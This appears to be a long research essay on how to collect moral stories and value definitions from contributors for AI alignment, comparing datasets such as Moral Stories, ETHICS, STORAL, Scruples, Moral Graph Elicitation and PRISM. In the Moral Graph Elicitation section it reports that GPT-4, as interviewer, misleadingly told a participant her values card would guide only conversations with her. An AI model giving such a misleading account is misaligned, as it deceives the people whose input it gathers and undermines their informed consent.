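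Workers had to keep each part to one sentence, usually of 10 to 30 words, and could not write the bad action by simply negating the good one. The researchers also asked them to avoid words such as "politely" for good actions and "cheat" for bad ones, because a model could otherwise classify the actions by vocabulary alone. Workers could say that none of the norms suited them and explain why, but the instructions discouraged this.

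Between June and September 2020, 130 people contributed stories. They had to pass a qualification round, and the researchers regularly checked some of their work and sent them comments. Of about 14,000 stories, 12,000 passed a final check, roughly 92 per contributor. The researchers adjusted the pay so that the median worker always earned more than $15 an hour. If a story took ten minutes, which is only a guess, it would have cost about $2.50, and all 14,000 about $35,000. At that price, the 64,800 stories in the earlier estimate would cost $162,000 before checking. That is far more than synthetic stories would cost, but probably much less than stories by expert authors.

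Emelin and colleagues tested what each part of the form adds by training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell moral actions from immoral ones. When the test stories had norms unlike those in training, the model labeled 84% of actions correctly from the action alone, 92% when it was also given the norm, and 93% when it was given the situation and intention as well, compared with 50% for guessing. These results give some support for pairing a story with a statement of the value behind it, although they only measure how well the model labeled actions, not how well it behaved.

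Accuracy rose to 99% when the model also had the consequences, and it stayed at 98% to 99% with the consequences alone. The workers had nearly always given good actions happy outcomes and bad actions unhappy ones, so the model could classify an action from its consequences alone. Emelin and colleagues say this pattern emerged naturally and is arguably true to life for the most part. An assistant still shouldn't learn to judge actions this way, because it should tell the truth even when the outcome is bad.

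A few workers wrote stories that did not fit this pattern. In one, a police interrogator wants information about a terror plot. He treats the suspect with respect, and the suspect refuses to speak. The story breaks the rule that both actions must achieve the intention, but it is one of the more instructive in the collection because the interrogator gives something up by being decent.

Later researchers have reused *Moral Stories* widely. For example, *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) translated all 12,000 stories into French with the help of native speakers. The stories are easy to reuse because they all have the same parts in the same order. A researcher can compare thousands of them, or remove one part and measure the effect.

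### Two scenes that differ by a few words

ETHICS, a test of moral understanding from the same year, gave contributors more choice of subject but much less space. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe how workers wrote its section on virtue. Each worker chose any two character traits and wrote a scenario for each, and the two scenarios had to be nearly identical. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift. In the first version he holds the door with his foot, which is polite, and in the second he presses the button to close it, which is rude. The researchers enforced the similarity using edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped to turn one text into the other.

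A single scenario about Eric would leave a model with too many possible explanations, such as that politeness has something to do with lifts or with men who run. The two scenarios have different right answers, so a rule that uses only what they have in common must get at least one wrong. To get both right, the model has to use the few words about what Eric does with the door. The second scenario also helps with the problem that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh met, because it differs only in the part that matters and so eliminates many of the general rules that would fit the first. *Goofus & Gallant* works on the same principle, but less precisely.

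Other workers then added traits that a scenario did not show. Three more people checked the traits, and the researchers kept a trait only if all three agreed. This produced almost 40,000 scenario-trait pairs. Each scenario comes with five traits, only one of which fits, so there are between 7,000 and 8,000 scenarios, most of them a sentence long.

The contrast did make the task hard for a simple program. A model that averaged the words in a scenario and ignored their order got all five traits right for 8.5% of the scenarios, compared with 8.2% for guessing. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, got 64.1%, but only 37.8% on a second set from which the researchers had removed the easier examples. These models are long obsolete, but this kind of contrast is still useful for testing what a model has learned from a story.

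This part of ETHICS comes close to the present proposal because Hendrycks and colleagues compare virtue ethics to learning from exemplars and let workers choose the traits. But a worker who wrote "polite" did not have to say what politeness requires. The check for agreement also removed anything on which people differ. If Mara offered her soup a third time in a scenario, the valley farmers would call her generous and the harbour workers might call her pushy. Neither word would be likely to pass the check unless all three reviewers came from the same place. Removing disagreement is reasonable in a test, which needs right answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out moral dilemmas, but it would be a serious loss in a collection meant to record differences.

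They also say that ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples, is large enough to measure what a model knows about ethics but too small to teach a model ethics. PALMS changed GPT-3's behaviour with far fewer examples, but it may mostly have steered the model towards text it had already seen.

### Stories people had already told

Organisers can also collect stories that already exist. Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, gathered 19,197 Chinese and 2,598 English texts from websites that publish moral tales. Their collection, STORAL, pairs each story with its moral. In one of the English stories, four cows are safe from lions and tigers as long as they graze together. After they quarrel and separate, the predators kill them one by one. The moral is "Unity is strength".

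Separating the morals from the stories took work because many texts had no phrase such as "the story tells us" to mark where the moral began, and some had a character state it. Guan and colleagues therefore hired a commercial team for the Chinese texts and three graduates for the English ones. These editors separated the two parts, cleaned up the language, and rejected texts that seemed discriminatory or would have needed much rewriting. The researchers avoided Mechanical Turk because they found it inconvenient for training people. Resources ran short, and they finished with 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English pairs. STORAL, which later work sometimes calls crowdsourced, drew its stories from whoever had written for the websites, and the people Guan and colleagues paid only edited them.

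The stories average about 300 words, several times the length of a *Moral Stories* entry, so they have room for a plot. Guan and colleagues accepted morals on any subject, virtuous or not, as long as they matched their stories. One of the English morals is "The strong and the weak cannot keep company". The collection is a faithful record of what people have told each other through stories, but someone would have to decide which morals an assistant should believe before using it for training.

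To test whether models could tell which moral a story supported, Guan and colleagues used software to replace one word of the moral with its opposite, turning "unity is strength" into "unity is weakness". This contrast is similar to the one in ETHICS but takes less work to produce. Swapping words works for proverbs, but it could not turn Mara's story into a convincing story about Ines.

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *MORABLES* with 709 fables, mostly from Western literature. They criticise STORAL for defining a story so loosely that it included forum anecdotes and extracts from Wikipedia. Their own sources were better, but some of the original morals reflected outdated values, so the team replaced these with new ones that fitted the story. Even a collection of fables like Aesop's therefore partly reflects researchers' judgments about what is right.

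*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) takes stories about people's own lives from a Reddit forum, where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments. From about six months of posts, the researchers extracted 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements. They argue that published fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people meet, and that text crowd workers write to order often contains patterns a model can exploit. The consequences in *Moral Stories* are an example.

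In one anecdote, the writer sees a salesman at the door, says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before the man can speak. The writer thinks this saved the salesman's time as well as their own, but a friend thinks it was rude. All seven voters sided with the writer. Asking people for a story about courtesy would probably not have produced this one, because people seldom illustrate a value with their own questionable behaviour. The anecdote also gives two people's reasons, which the form in *Moral Stories* has no place for.

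*Scruples* also records how many voters chose each verdict, so a model can learn when a case divides people. ETHICS took longer scenarios from the same forum but kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, apart from a small separate set of contested ones. The two collections differ because the teams wanted to measure different things, and the difference shows how much organisers can change a collection after contributors have finished writing.

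Anecdotes of this kind have drawbacks as exemplars. The writers want a verdict on a quarrel, so the stories are full of conflict and contain little ordinary kindness. In a sample, 54.4% of the judgements blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the writer. Perhaps people who ask strangers for a verdict are usually in the right, but they may also tell the story in their own favour. The writers also never agreed to have their stories used as exemplars. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they did not notify the people whose posts they used, because the posts were public. This may be acceptable for a test of language models, but it fits badly with a project meant to give people a say, because people who don't know their story has been used can't explain what they meant by it.

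### Open calls and prizes

Some stories are collected through open calls, which anyone can answer. The forum LessWrong invites stories about AI systems that behave well, under the tag Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction. The stated purpose is to build a body of text for training language models, so that a short prompt could later elicit the whole pattern of good behaviour. Contributors can post new fiction or link to existing work, in text, comics, video or audio, and can suggest edits to existing stories that have flaws. Writers of new stories must waive their copyright or give everyone permission to train aligned models on the text, so the rights are settled before anyone collects the stories.

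The tag gives writers more freedom over form than over content. The forum wants fictional characters in fictional settings because the role models are supposed to be far more selfless than real people. This would suit a writer who already has a view of how an ideal AI should behave. The valley farmer might not see what she could add, since she knows a lot about suppers but perhaps nothing about AI.

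The AI Fables Writing Contest received between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how they are counted. A writing retreat produced about 21 more stories and scripts. Some entrants were new to fiction and others wrote regularly. First prize went to Richard Ngo's *The King and the Golem*, which is about how hard it is to know that anything deserves trust. The organisers paid prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500, or between $75 and $91 per submission, compared with perhaps $2.50 for a *Moral Stories* entry. The contest writing was more individual, and included a poem and an illustrated fable in rhyme. But most of the entries the organisers singled out explain problems with AI rather than show somebody acting well. In the second-place story, people defer to a machine that makes better decisions than they do, until its small mistakes add up to a catastrophe. A model could learn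 something from this, but it would have to identify the story as a warning.

A 2026 project offers $5,000 in prizes for writing about AI systems that protect animals and other non-human beings. A visitor types a prompt on a website, without logging in, and a language model writes a story or an essay. The organisers say this takes thirty seconds. The software varies the style, setting and species at random, removes common faults of machine writing, and then scores the text for compassion. The score measures how strongly the text activates a pattern associated with compassion inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The organisers describe the score as a supplement to human judgement.

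Here people contribute only prompts for synthetic stories, which a model then writes. The organisers argue that prompts from real people make the collection more diverse. They may be right, since someone who works with oysters might think of a case that no researcher would. But the model would have to supply the kind of detail that made Frank's trip to the moose lodge worth reading. The prizes for the highest scores are another problem, because they reward whatever Llama's internal pattern responds to, and contributors can keep trying prompts until their score rises.

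This project's organisers plan to offer the texts to AI companies for midtraining. As of October 2026, no developer is publicly known to have trained a model on texts from the project, the contest or the LessWrong tag.

### Fitting Mara into a form

Suppose the valley farmer who wrote about Mara had received the *Moral Stories* form instead of an open invitation, and the norm was that a good host makes sure her guests have eaten. The farmer could easily fill in the situation and the intention, then write that Mara offers the soup three times and Tomas eats. But the form also requires an immoral action, and the obvious one is that Mara accepts the first refusal and puts the plates away. Ines does this in the other record, where it is a kindness. To complete the form, the farmer would have ended up criticising the harbour workers, which she never meant to do.

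With a blank page, she could have told the story as she wanted and kept the glance at the pot. But the organisers would then have had to work out which of thousands of such stories concern hospitality, whether a refusal means the same thing in different stories, and whether each writer approves of what the characters do. STORAL needed hired editors just to separate morals from stories. Lourie and colleagues could process their anecdotes automatically only because the forum already had conventions for titles and votes. A tight form makes contributions clean and easy to compare, but it loses the context and the writer's voice that free narrative keeps, and these cannot be recovered later.

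This favours letting contributors write the story freely first, then adding structure with a few short questions about where it takes place, who would find the conduct normal, and what would have been wrong in that situation. The last question should be optional and ask for something that the contributor's own neighbours would object to. The valley farmer might answer that Mara would have been wrong to start her own supper while Tomas sat there hungry, which makes a useful contrast without accusing anyone at the harbour. Paid workers would need to be paid for the extra time these questions take.

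The contributor would also have to say what the value is, which can be hard even for people who can tell a good story about it. *Moral Stories* supplied the norm, ETHICS asked for a one-word trait, and STORAL took its morals from websites.

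## How can people be asked to say what they value?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman report that people asked directly what they value usually answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans instead. When the researchers asked Americans what a chatbot should consider before advising a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion, some began with lines like "Abortion is murder". Such an answer makes the speaker's position clear, but it gives a chatbot little guidance on how to talk to the girl and none on other subjects.

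The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same study, suggests possible reasons for such answers. "Talk to the local religious leader" is a rule, and the reason for it may be that the girl needs wise people in her life who can advise her. The reason for "her body, her choice" may be that people have to live with the decisions they make. These reasons are compatible, even though the slogans come from opposing sides.

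Single words cause a different problem because people can mean different things by them. Of three people who say they value honesty, one may mean matching claims to the evidence, another choosing words the listener won't misunderstand, and the third speaking from the heart even when it is risky. An assistant that learned only the word could follow one of these meanings and violate another. Large surveys rarely resolve this ambiguity. The World Values Survey asks some 60,000 people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but, as the Institute points out, it never asks what they think science or faith protects.

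If the valley farmer who wrote about Mara were simply asked what she values, she would probably say "hospitality" or "nobody should leave my house hungry". The second answer is more useful, but Klingefjord and his colleagues would still call it a rule. It leaves out how she knows that a guest is hungry.

### An interview with a chatbot

Klingefjord and his colleagues propose Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people instead of just asking them what they value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count a criterion for making a choice as a value only if it matters to the person for more than its usefulness. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

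The interviewer, which was GPT-4 in their trial, therefore asks what people pay attention to when they choose. If someone answers with a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask for a story about a time they lived by the value. If no story comes to mind, it asks about someone they admire and what that person would notice. This last question is close to Zagzebski's theory that people learn what is good from those they admire.

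The model uses the answers to write a values card, which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. The person can ask for changes until the card seems right. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full. The participant had given the most ideological answer to the abortion question, according to a language model that rated them all. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. GPT-4 asked several times about decisions in which her faith had guided her. She recalled that she had once thought she was pregnant at college and would have had an abortion, although she was already a Christian. Looking back, she noticed how frightened she had been and how little she had thought about the outcome. GPT-4 then wrote this card, given here in paraphrase:

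| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| **Title** | Religious adherence |
| **Instruction** | ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. |
| **What to pay attention to** | Situations in which the user's faith guides a decision |
| | Feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from following religious principles |
| | Actions that fit the user's beliefs |
| | The consequences of not keeping to those beliefs |

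She agreed with the card only for Christian users, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card reflected her personal values and would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. That was misleading, since the Institute was collecting cards to tune one model for everybody. She finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the card does not include that condition.

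Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success, and GPT-4 did get her to talk about her life instead of repeating a slogan. But the card leaves out how frightened she had been, which was the most revealing thing she told it. The chatbot in the example would be advising just such a person, a frightened student who has not thought things through. The method uses personal stories to arrive at a list and then discards the stories. A project that wants exemplar stories could run the same interview and keep both the stories and the list.

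The interview might work better for the valley farmer. If GPT-4 asked her what she pays attention to when a guest says no, she would have to mention something like the glance at the pot. That would improve her definition, because a host who looks for signs of hunger has a reason to stop when there are none.

### Which value is wiser?

To work out which card a model should follow, Klingefjord and colleagues first merge cards that express the same value, and 95% of participants felt that the merged card still represented them well. They then ask people to compare different values. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because it clarifies what really mattered or because it balances that with another concern.

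Few people could apply this definition to two bare lists, so GPT-4 writes a story about somebody who moves from one value to the other. In an example about motivation, the values are inspiring discipline and igniting curiosity. GPT-4 first names achievement and personal growth as what both are about. It then writes what the character came to understand and how each item on the old list changed as a result. In the finished story, the narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted. The narrator then gets excited while talking with a friend about astronomy, and happily spends hours on research without needing discipline.

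Each participant reads three such stories and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each became wiser. If most say yes and few disagree, the moral graph gets a link from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. Participants linked discipline to curiosity in this way, but they did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, both of which seemed important.

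The links produce a ranking through PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to order web pages. In its simplest form, the score of a value v is

r(v) = (1 − d) + d · Σ r(u) / n(u)

The sum covers every value u with a link to v, n(u) is the number of links that leave u, and d is usually 0.85. A value scores well if it is wiser than other values that score well. Here is an invented graph for the moment when a guest turns down food:

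| Value | Judged wiser than | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep offering | Nothing | 0.15 |
| Accept the first no | Nothing | 0.15 |
| Notice what the guest wants | Keep offering; accept the first no | 0.41 |
| Spare the guest embarrassment | Notice what the guest wants | 0.49 |

Sparing embarrassment ranks above noticing what the guest wants, even though it has one direct win to the other's two, because its win was over a strong value. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. The ranking assumes that wisdom carries over from link to link. They say this seems to hold for one step but needs more research.

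In the example, the method ranks Mara's and Ines's values joint last, and the winner is a value that both hosts could accept. It is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether to offer the soup a third time. Mara might think that the third offer spares Tomas the embarrassment of asking, while Ines might think it causes embarrassment.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that PageRank finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. As evidence, they identified 60 conversations on the abortion question with people who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, informed autonomy, came up in about 13 of them (22%). It rose in the PageRank ranking as they counted more people's judgements, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging but limited to one value on one question.

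### Five hundred Americans

The trial involved 500 people, recruited through the paid research site Prolific to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three deliberately divisive prompts. One was the question about abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old son refused to do his homework, and the third asked which weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values with 100 links.

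Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. They also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's comments, and the interviews scored higher on every relevant survey question. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans and Democrats often started from different values but agreed on a third that was wiser than either. The institute considered 71 possible links from one value to a wiser one that had enough votes, and dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

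The paper also reports that 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, but it describes this figure in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These are different results, since a person can think the outcome was fair and still prefer their own value.

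Participants may also have agreed on the links partly because of how GPT-4 told the stories. It was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Someone could easily write a touching story in the other direction, about a curious dabbler who learns discipline and finally finishes something. Researchers could show each version to half of the participants and see whether they still agree on the direction of the link. One reason to run this test is that Wu and Piper found that readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to their neighbours'.

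Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the cards apply beyond the prompt that produced them by showing participants a mix of cards from all three prompts. People chose cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. This could mean that the values generalise well, or that the cards are so broad that they fit almost anything. The researchers had also already selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own.

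Klingefjord and colleagues name two important limits of their study. All the participants were American, and the researchers say they don't yet know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. They also asked participants which values they would use themselves, although a language model was to act on the answers. The best values for a human therapist, for example, may not be the best for an AI system in that role. Similarly, Mara can see Tomas glance at the pot but an assistant in a text conversation can't, so persistence may be kind from her but irritating from a chatbot.

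The participants had judged only the process, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The Institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### Talking about examples

Many people find it easier to object to something than to define what they want. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, applied this idea with four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers showed participants conversations between a user and a chatbot and asked whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, instead of asking participants what they valued.

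For each group, the researchers consulted four experts, such as journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, about the hostile speech its members meet online. They then used one chatbot to try to provoke another into producing such speech. From hundreds of results on each theme, they picked six to ten borderline examples per session, neither harmless nor plainly abusive, because those show where people draw the line. They also saw no use in exposing anyone to the worst material.

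The 44 participants first rated the examples on a seven-point scale and could explain their ratings. They then met online in eight groups for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and each participant received $150. Bergman and colleagues chose discussion over a survey because people who hear other views often come to understand their own better. Afterwards, the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules for chatbots, and experts on the communities reviewed the rules.

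This approach would suit the valley farmer. If she read a conversation in which an assistant told a host to clear the plates after the first no, she would probably object at once and give most of her definition in explaining why. But she could only react to what the organisers showed her. *STELA* was about toxic and hateful speech, so it was better suited to finding out what people wanted a chatbot to avoid than whom they admired. It also produced rules, which leave out the experiences people used to explain them.

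### Finishing somebody else's story

In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) have people reveal their values by completing an unfinished story. In one story, two parents go back to work after the birth of their baby and need help with childcare at the end of the day. They visit an online shop for robot nannies, copy their friends' choices as a starting point, and begin to change the robot's personality, skin colour and gender. The story breaks off there, and the participant writes what happens next.

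Liao and Muller, two researchers at IBM, then looked for values in the completions. Some were familiar, such as trust, or accountability, which here meant a nanny that is punctual and never has accidents. Others were specific to childcare, such as passing on the family's language and habits, or leaving the parents enough quality time with the baby. People differed widely on how much independence the robot should have and how much privacy the family needed. A general list of values might have included privacy but would probably have missed the family's habits.

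The format affected what people revealed. In interviews they gave reasons for their choices, including which values they put first and which conflicted. When they wrote alone, they explored consequences more readily and added long passages about what happened afterwards. Liao and Muller expected a group to have trouble agreeing on one nanny, so they asked a workshop to design the shop's list of options instead, which let everyone add what they cared about without having to win an argument.

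The people who write a story's opening still influence the answers. In another unfinished story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice and suggested, for example, hiring people for the most expensive varieties and using robots for the rest. The blank space let them do this. The fixed form in *Moral Stories*, with one good act and one bad act, would have made it much harder.

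This trial was very small, with six volunteers and one short workshop. It also left researchers to name the values, which is risky when the researchers come from elsewhere. Suppose a story opens with a guest who arrives after dark, says he has eaten, and looks at the stove. The valley farmer and the harbour worker could both finish the story easily, and their hosts' actions would make the difference between them clear. But a researcher from the harbour might file the farmer's ending under "pressure". The farmer should get to name the value herself after writing her ending.

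We know little about whether people reveal more of what they value when asked through a story or when asked for reasons. *CrowdKing* (Petrov, Lu and Beekman, 2025), a study by three students at Delft University of Technology, compared the two with eight participants. Most chose a proportional division when they answered plain questions about fairness. More chose the option labelled "equal" when the question was a story in which they ruled a kingdom, or when they had to give reasons. Stories and reasons together produced the widest range of answers. However, two of the story responses were invalid, each version used different dilemmas, and only the combined version offered a compromise as an option, which may explain much of the range. The study is only a reason to run a larger one.

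### Noticing a value when something goes wrong

All these methods ask for values in one sitting, when people can report only what comes to mind. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a two-week diary of moments when a response did not fit the situation. Each entry recorded what the person wanted, what the model did, how the person reacted and how the exchange ended. The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours to work out why these moments had mattered.

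The researchers gave participants a definition of values but no list to choose from, to avoid suggesting answers. They first asked what had happened, then why it was a concern, and finally what value was at stake. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Another, who was planning research with vulnerable people, read that her design didn't reflect lived experience unless it involved people in the middle of a mental health crisis. From entries like these, participants arrived at values such as research integrity, respect and human care.

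Arzberger and colleagues found that values rarely came up explicitly but showed through breakdowns and discomfort. A diary can catch values that people find too obvious to mention until something violates them. The valley farmer might never think to write that a guest should not have to ask for food, but she would notice that she believes it if an assistant planned a supper for her and left out the guest who had said he wasn't hungry.

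A diary also shows whether a definition works in practice. A contributor could write a definition, spend two weeks noting where people or machines broke it or followed it too literally, and then revise it. Even with this preparation, participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value, so contributors would still need something like the interview. The 12 participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and some had no interest in learning how to correct a model. A farmer at harvest time may have even less patience for a diary. A large project would do better to ask a few willing contributors to keep one than to require it of everybody.

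### Do people need to define their values at all?

Some researchers think a project can collect people's verdicts on particular cases instead of relying on definitions. Their model is case law, in which judges decide a new dispute by comparing it with earlier ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because people may agree about a case even when they could not agree on the principle behind it. Its author has since begun working with these researchers.

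Feng, Chen and colleagues describe how to build such a collection in *Case Repositories* (2023). They begin with real questions from online forums, such as one from the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and wants legal advice. In workshops, experts name the facts that would change how an AI system should answer, such as whether any players are children. A language model then writes new versions of the case in which those facts differ. Finally, members of the public judge which kind of answer is appropriate, such as a refusal, general advice, specific legal facts or a follow-up question. Twenty legal experts took part in the workshops, but the public's step was still a proposal. Feng and colleagues offer the method as a complement to written principles.

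*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether earlier verdicts guide decisions better than written rules do. Three Reddit communities decided which comments to remove, and two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. For each new comment or post, a program found past cases with similar text. A person or a language model then marked which of these were true precedents, and the verdicts on those precedents determined the decision. In four of the five groups, these decisions matched the group's own judgements significantly better than decisions based on written guidelines did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 when a language model did.

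The gain appeared only when the precedents were binding. People who studied the same cases but decided for themselves did not do significantly better than those given the guidelines. This suggests that a few examples are not enough to teach outsiders a group's judgement, although the group's past verdicts can substitute for it.

The hospitality example shows why verdicts alone are not always enough. Suppose the collection holds ten cases in which valley farmers approved of a host who kept offering food. A new guest, Lena, turns down a glass of wine. The program would retrieve Mara's story, since both texts describe a guest refusing a host's offer in the evening. Someone must then decide whether to treat wine the same way as soup. Lena may have given up drinking, in which case a third offer would be cruel. The ten verdicts don't explain why Mara was right, but her author's definition does.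 It ties the repeated offers to hunger, which is not a reason to keep offering Lena wine.

Feng and colleagues could respond by adding cases. An expert would point out that it matters what the host offers and why the guest refuses, a language model would write the variations, and the farmers would judge them. With enough cases, there would be a precedent that fits Lena's situation. But somebody has to think of those distinctions first, and the farmer's definition is the obvious place to look for them. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that the case-law approach needs people to decide in advance who the experts are. That is fairly easy for legal advice, where experts have licences and degrees, but there are no such credentials for hospitality.

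Definitions fail in a different way, by hiding disagreement. The valley farmers and the harbour workers could all sign the statement that a guest should feel at ease while still disagreeing about the soup. A single case reveals that disagreement at once. Cases can also reveal agreement that definitions obscure. Both groups would probably want Mara to stop if Tomas told her he was fasting, even though they disagree about what a plain no means.

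Chen and Zhang's comparison used existing community guidelines and instructions for labelling toxic posts. They didn't test definitions that contributors had written to go with their own cases, so their results don't show that definitions are useless. The gain in accuracy from adding the norm in *Moral Stories* suggests that contributors' definitions would help.

Once a contributor has written her story, a project could help her put the value into words and then have her judge a few variations on it. If a verdict doesn't fit the definition, she can change whichever she thinks is wrong. The valley farmer, for example, wrote that she keeps offering, with no limit. If she then judges a version in which Tomas refuses a fifth time, she might decide that by then he means it, and add that to her definition.

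## Whose values and stories end up in the collection?

A project can collect values and stories only from the people it reaches. A farmer might never hear of a website that pays for stories, or might find that its form is in a language she doesn't write. She would also need a free evening and some reason to trust strangers with a story about her neighbours. These barriers exclude far more people from some groups than from others.

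### Who is there to be asked

PRISM is one of the best-documented attempts to involve a wider range of people in alignment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the paid research site Prolific. Participants filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The study did not collect stories, and the closest thing to a value definition was a short text in which participants described their core beliefs, often mentioning honesty, hard work and empathy.

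Outside Britain and the United States, most of Prolific's workers are in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran 33 country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places, and balanced each study by gender where they could. A country needed at least two eligible workers to get its own study, and all participants had to speak English. Quotas can't include people who never signed up to the platform, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only 10% said they were not familiar with language models.

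Offering more languages helps, but some people rarely write in their own language. Guaraní, a mainly oral language, has nearly seven million speakers in Paraguay, Bolivia and Argentina. JournalismAI's *Guarani AI* describes organisers there recording speech at *mingas*, gatherings based on a Latin American tradition of collective work. A story project could do the same and transcribe the recordings, which would also suit people who tell stories better than they write them.

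Paid contributors may also write what they think the client wants. Oriane Peter and Kate Devlin warn in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that people who label data under heavy workloads and strict quality rules tend to put the client's expectations ahead of their own views. A company could therefore hire from 40 groups and get similar answers from all of them. The valley farmer might leave out Mara's third offer of soup if she suspected a foreign company would find it rude.

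### How much depends on who is asked

Kirk and colleagues found that different people preferred different models. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models are long obsolete, and some of the differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy.

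They then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a panel of participants at random, let it pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a poor model. In the United States, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Compared with the representative panels' choices, the models chosen by panels of 100 white people seemed to suit the population as a whole better, but to suit people who weren't white less well.

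The last result is a reason not to judge a collection by average satisfaction, which can rise while a minority ends up worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample lacked majority support, with participants preferring it at most 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer.

### A representative sample or a wide one

Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States that were meant to match census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, though both deviated somewhat from recent figures. Each sample needed at least 300 people, so the two countries took up at least 600 of the 1,500 places. The researchers acknowledge that this tilts PRISM towards two Western nations that are already over-represented in AI research.

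Any project with a fixed budget has this problem. A representative sample mirrors a population, so a group that makes up 1% of the population gets 1% of the places. Coverage means hearing from enough members of each group to learn how they live and where they disagree. Suppose a project can afford 1,000 contributors in an invented country with four groups:

| | In proportion to population | Equal numbers | 100 each, the rest in proportion |
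|---|---|---|---|
| **Valley farmers (70%)** | 700 | 250 | 520 |
| **Harbour workers (25%)** | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| **Hill shepherds (4%)** | 40 | 250 | 124 |
| **Salt makers (1%)** | 10 | 250 | 106 |
| **Effective sample size for the whole country** | 1,000 | 451 | 829 |
| **Chance of including a custom kept by one salt maker in 20** | 40% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The effective sample size is the number of people in a simple random sample who would give an equally precise picture of the country. To estimate national opinion from equal groups, the organisers would have to count each farmer's answer more heavily than each salt maker's, and uneven weights make the estimate less precise. If W is a group's share of the population and n is its number of contributors, a standard approximation is

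effective size = 1 / Σ (W² / n)

The chance in the last row is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of salt makers. With ten salt makers, the project would more likely than not miss the custom.

No division of the 1,000 places is best on both measures. The third does fairly well here only because there are four groups. With 40 groups, a minimum of 25 contributors each would use all the places, leaving none to distribute by population.

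A collection of stories mainly needs good examples of each view, while a survey has to estimate how many people hold it. Organisers can find out separately how common each view is, but they would have to record that with the stories. Otherwise, a model trained on equal numbers of stories from four groups could treat the customs of a small group, such as salt makers, as those of a quarter of the country.

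### What counts as a group

The table makes groups look more distinct than they are. People who share a country, language, religion, class or age group often differ in the others. The valley farmer can't speak for the whole valley. She might also be a grandmother, a landowner and a member of a religious minority, and the young man who works for her might agree with the harbour workers about soup. Peter and Devlin describe cultures as the product of continuing argument among their members, so two contributors who contradict each other may both represent their group well.

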